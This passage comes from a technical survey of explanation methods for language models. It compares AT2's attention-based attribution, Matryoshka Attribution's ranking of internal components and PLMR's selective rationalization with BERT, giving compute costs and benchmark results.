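where $\mathrm{Attn}_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the words of the answer. Training hides each part with probability one half. It chooses the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible parts correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the original answer. AT2 uses no mutual information. It learns from what happens when text is missing, so it addresses the model's reliance on a passage more directly than L2X's objective does.

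Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. A new explanation then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, while the slow approach needs at least 32 passes for similar quality. AT2 therefore uses less compute overall after about 2,030 answers.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested its method, AT2, with two models on four sets of documents and with a third model on its own intermediate reasoning, using 400 examples per data set. It measured how much removing the five highest-scoring parts lowered the answer's probability, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 performed better than gradients or a plain average over all attention heads, and about as well as the slow method that uses many deletions, so amortisation lost little accuracy in this case.

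AT2 also did about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. This is probably because its inputs are attention weights, which the language model computes anew for each document. L2X's explainer has no such information about how the model processed the input. However, AT2 needs access to the model's internals.

AT2's scores also helped the models answer questions. In a test with 4,000 questions, each came with several passages, only two of them relevant. Keeping only the passages that scored highest improved the answers more than the slow approach with 32 deletions did.

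### One ranking of a model's internal parts

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a language model's internal components, such as attention heads, instead of its input words. Each training step uses a pair of inputs with different correct answers and a randomly chosen number $k$. A soft mask keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components as they are on the first input and moves the others towards their values on the second. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its answer to the first input.

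Because $k$ changes at every step, the method learns a single ranking that has to work at every size, whereas L2X must be retrained for each $k$. The older mask-learning methods that Arora and colleagues tested also needed separate training for different sizes, and they used about 50 times as much compute.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method finds the components that matter for a task, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains as more top-ranked components are kept. It can exceed 1 because this preference can be stronger in a partial model than in the whole one. On a second measure, which counts only whether the preference remains and gives small subsets more weight, Matryoshka attribution beat Integrated Gradients for some types of component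 and came close behind it for others.

Arora and colleagues train their method to minimise the error on the task, not to maximise mutual information. The method learns one list of scores for a whole data set, so it isn't an amortised explainer. They name a network that produces scores for each example as future work.

### Pretrained transformers as explainers

A more powerful network might be expected to make a better explainer. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found the opposite when they replaced the small recurrent networks (GRUs) in several rationale methods with BERT. The scores measure agreement with human annotations on reviews of beer aroma:

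| Method | GRU, 1 layer | GRU, 3 layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| Invariant method | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |

Adding layers to the GRU helped, so size alone wasn't the problem. With BERT, the predictor often gave the right label from nearly meaningless words. In 47.7% of test reviews, the prediction was correct even though the explainer had found less than 20% of the annotated words and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation or words such as articles and prepositions.

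Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's layers, each of which mixes information from the whole text into every word's representation. By the last layer, the representations of different words are much more alike, so the explainer has difficulty distinguishing "delicious" from "the". The predictor is also powerful enough to learn from a poor selection of words.

To fix this, PLMR uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers as the explainer and the rest as the predictor. The explainer discards irrelevant words in stages, before the representations become too similar. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which discourages it from adapting to bad selections. On beer reviews, with about 10% of the text selected, PLMR scored 64.0 for aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method that used BERT. It also beat the best GRU methods in eight of nine comparisons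 on these reviews, by up to 9.1 points.

These scores show that PLMR selects words that people consider relevant, but its explanations may not be faithful. If the predictor receives the explainer's representations of the selected words, those representations already contain information from the rest of the review, so hiding the other words would not keep their content from the predictor.
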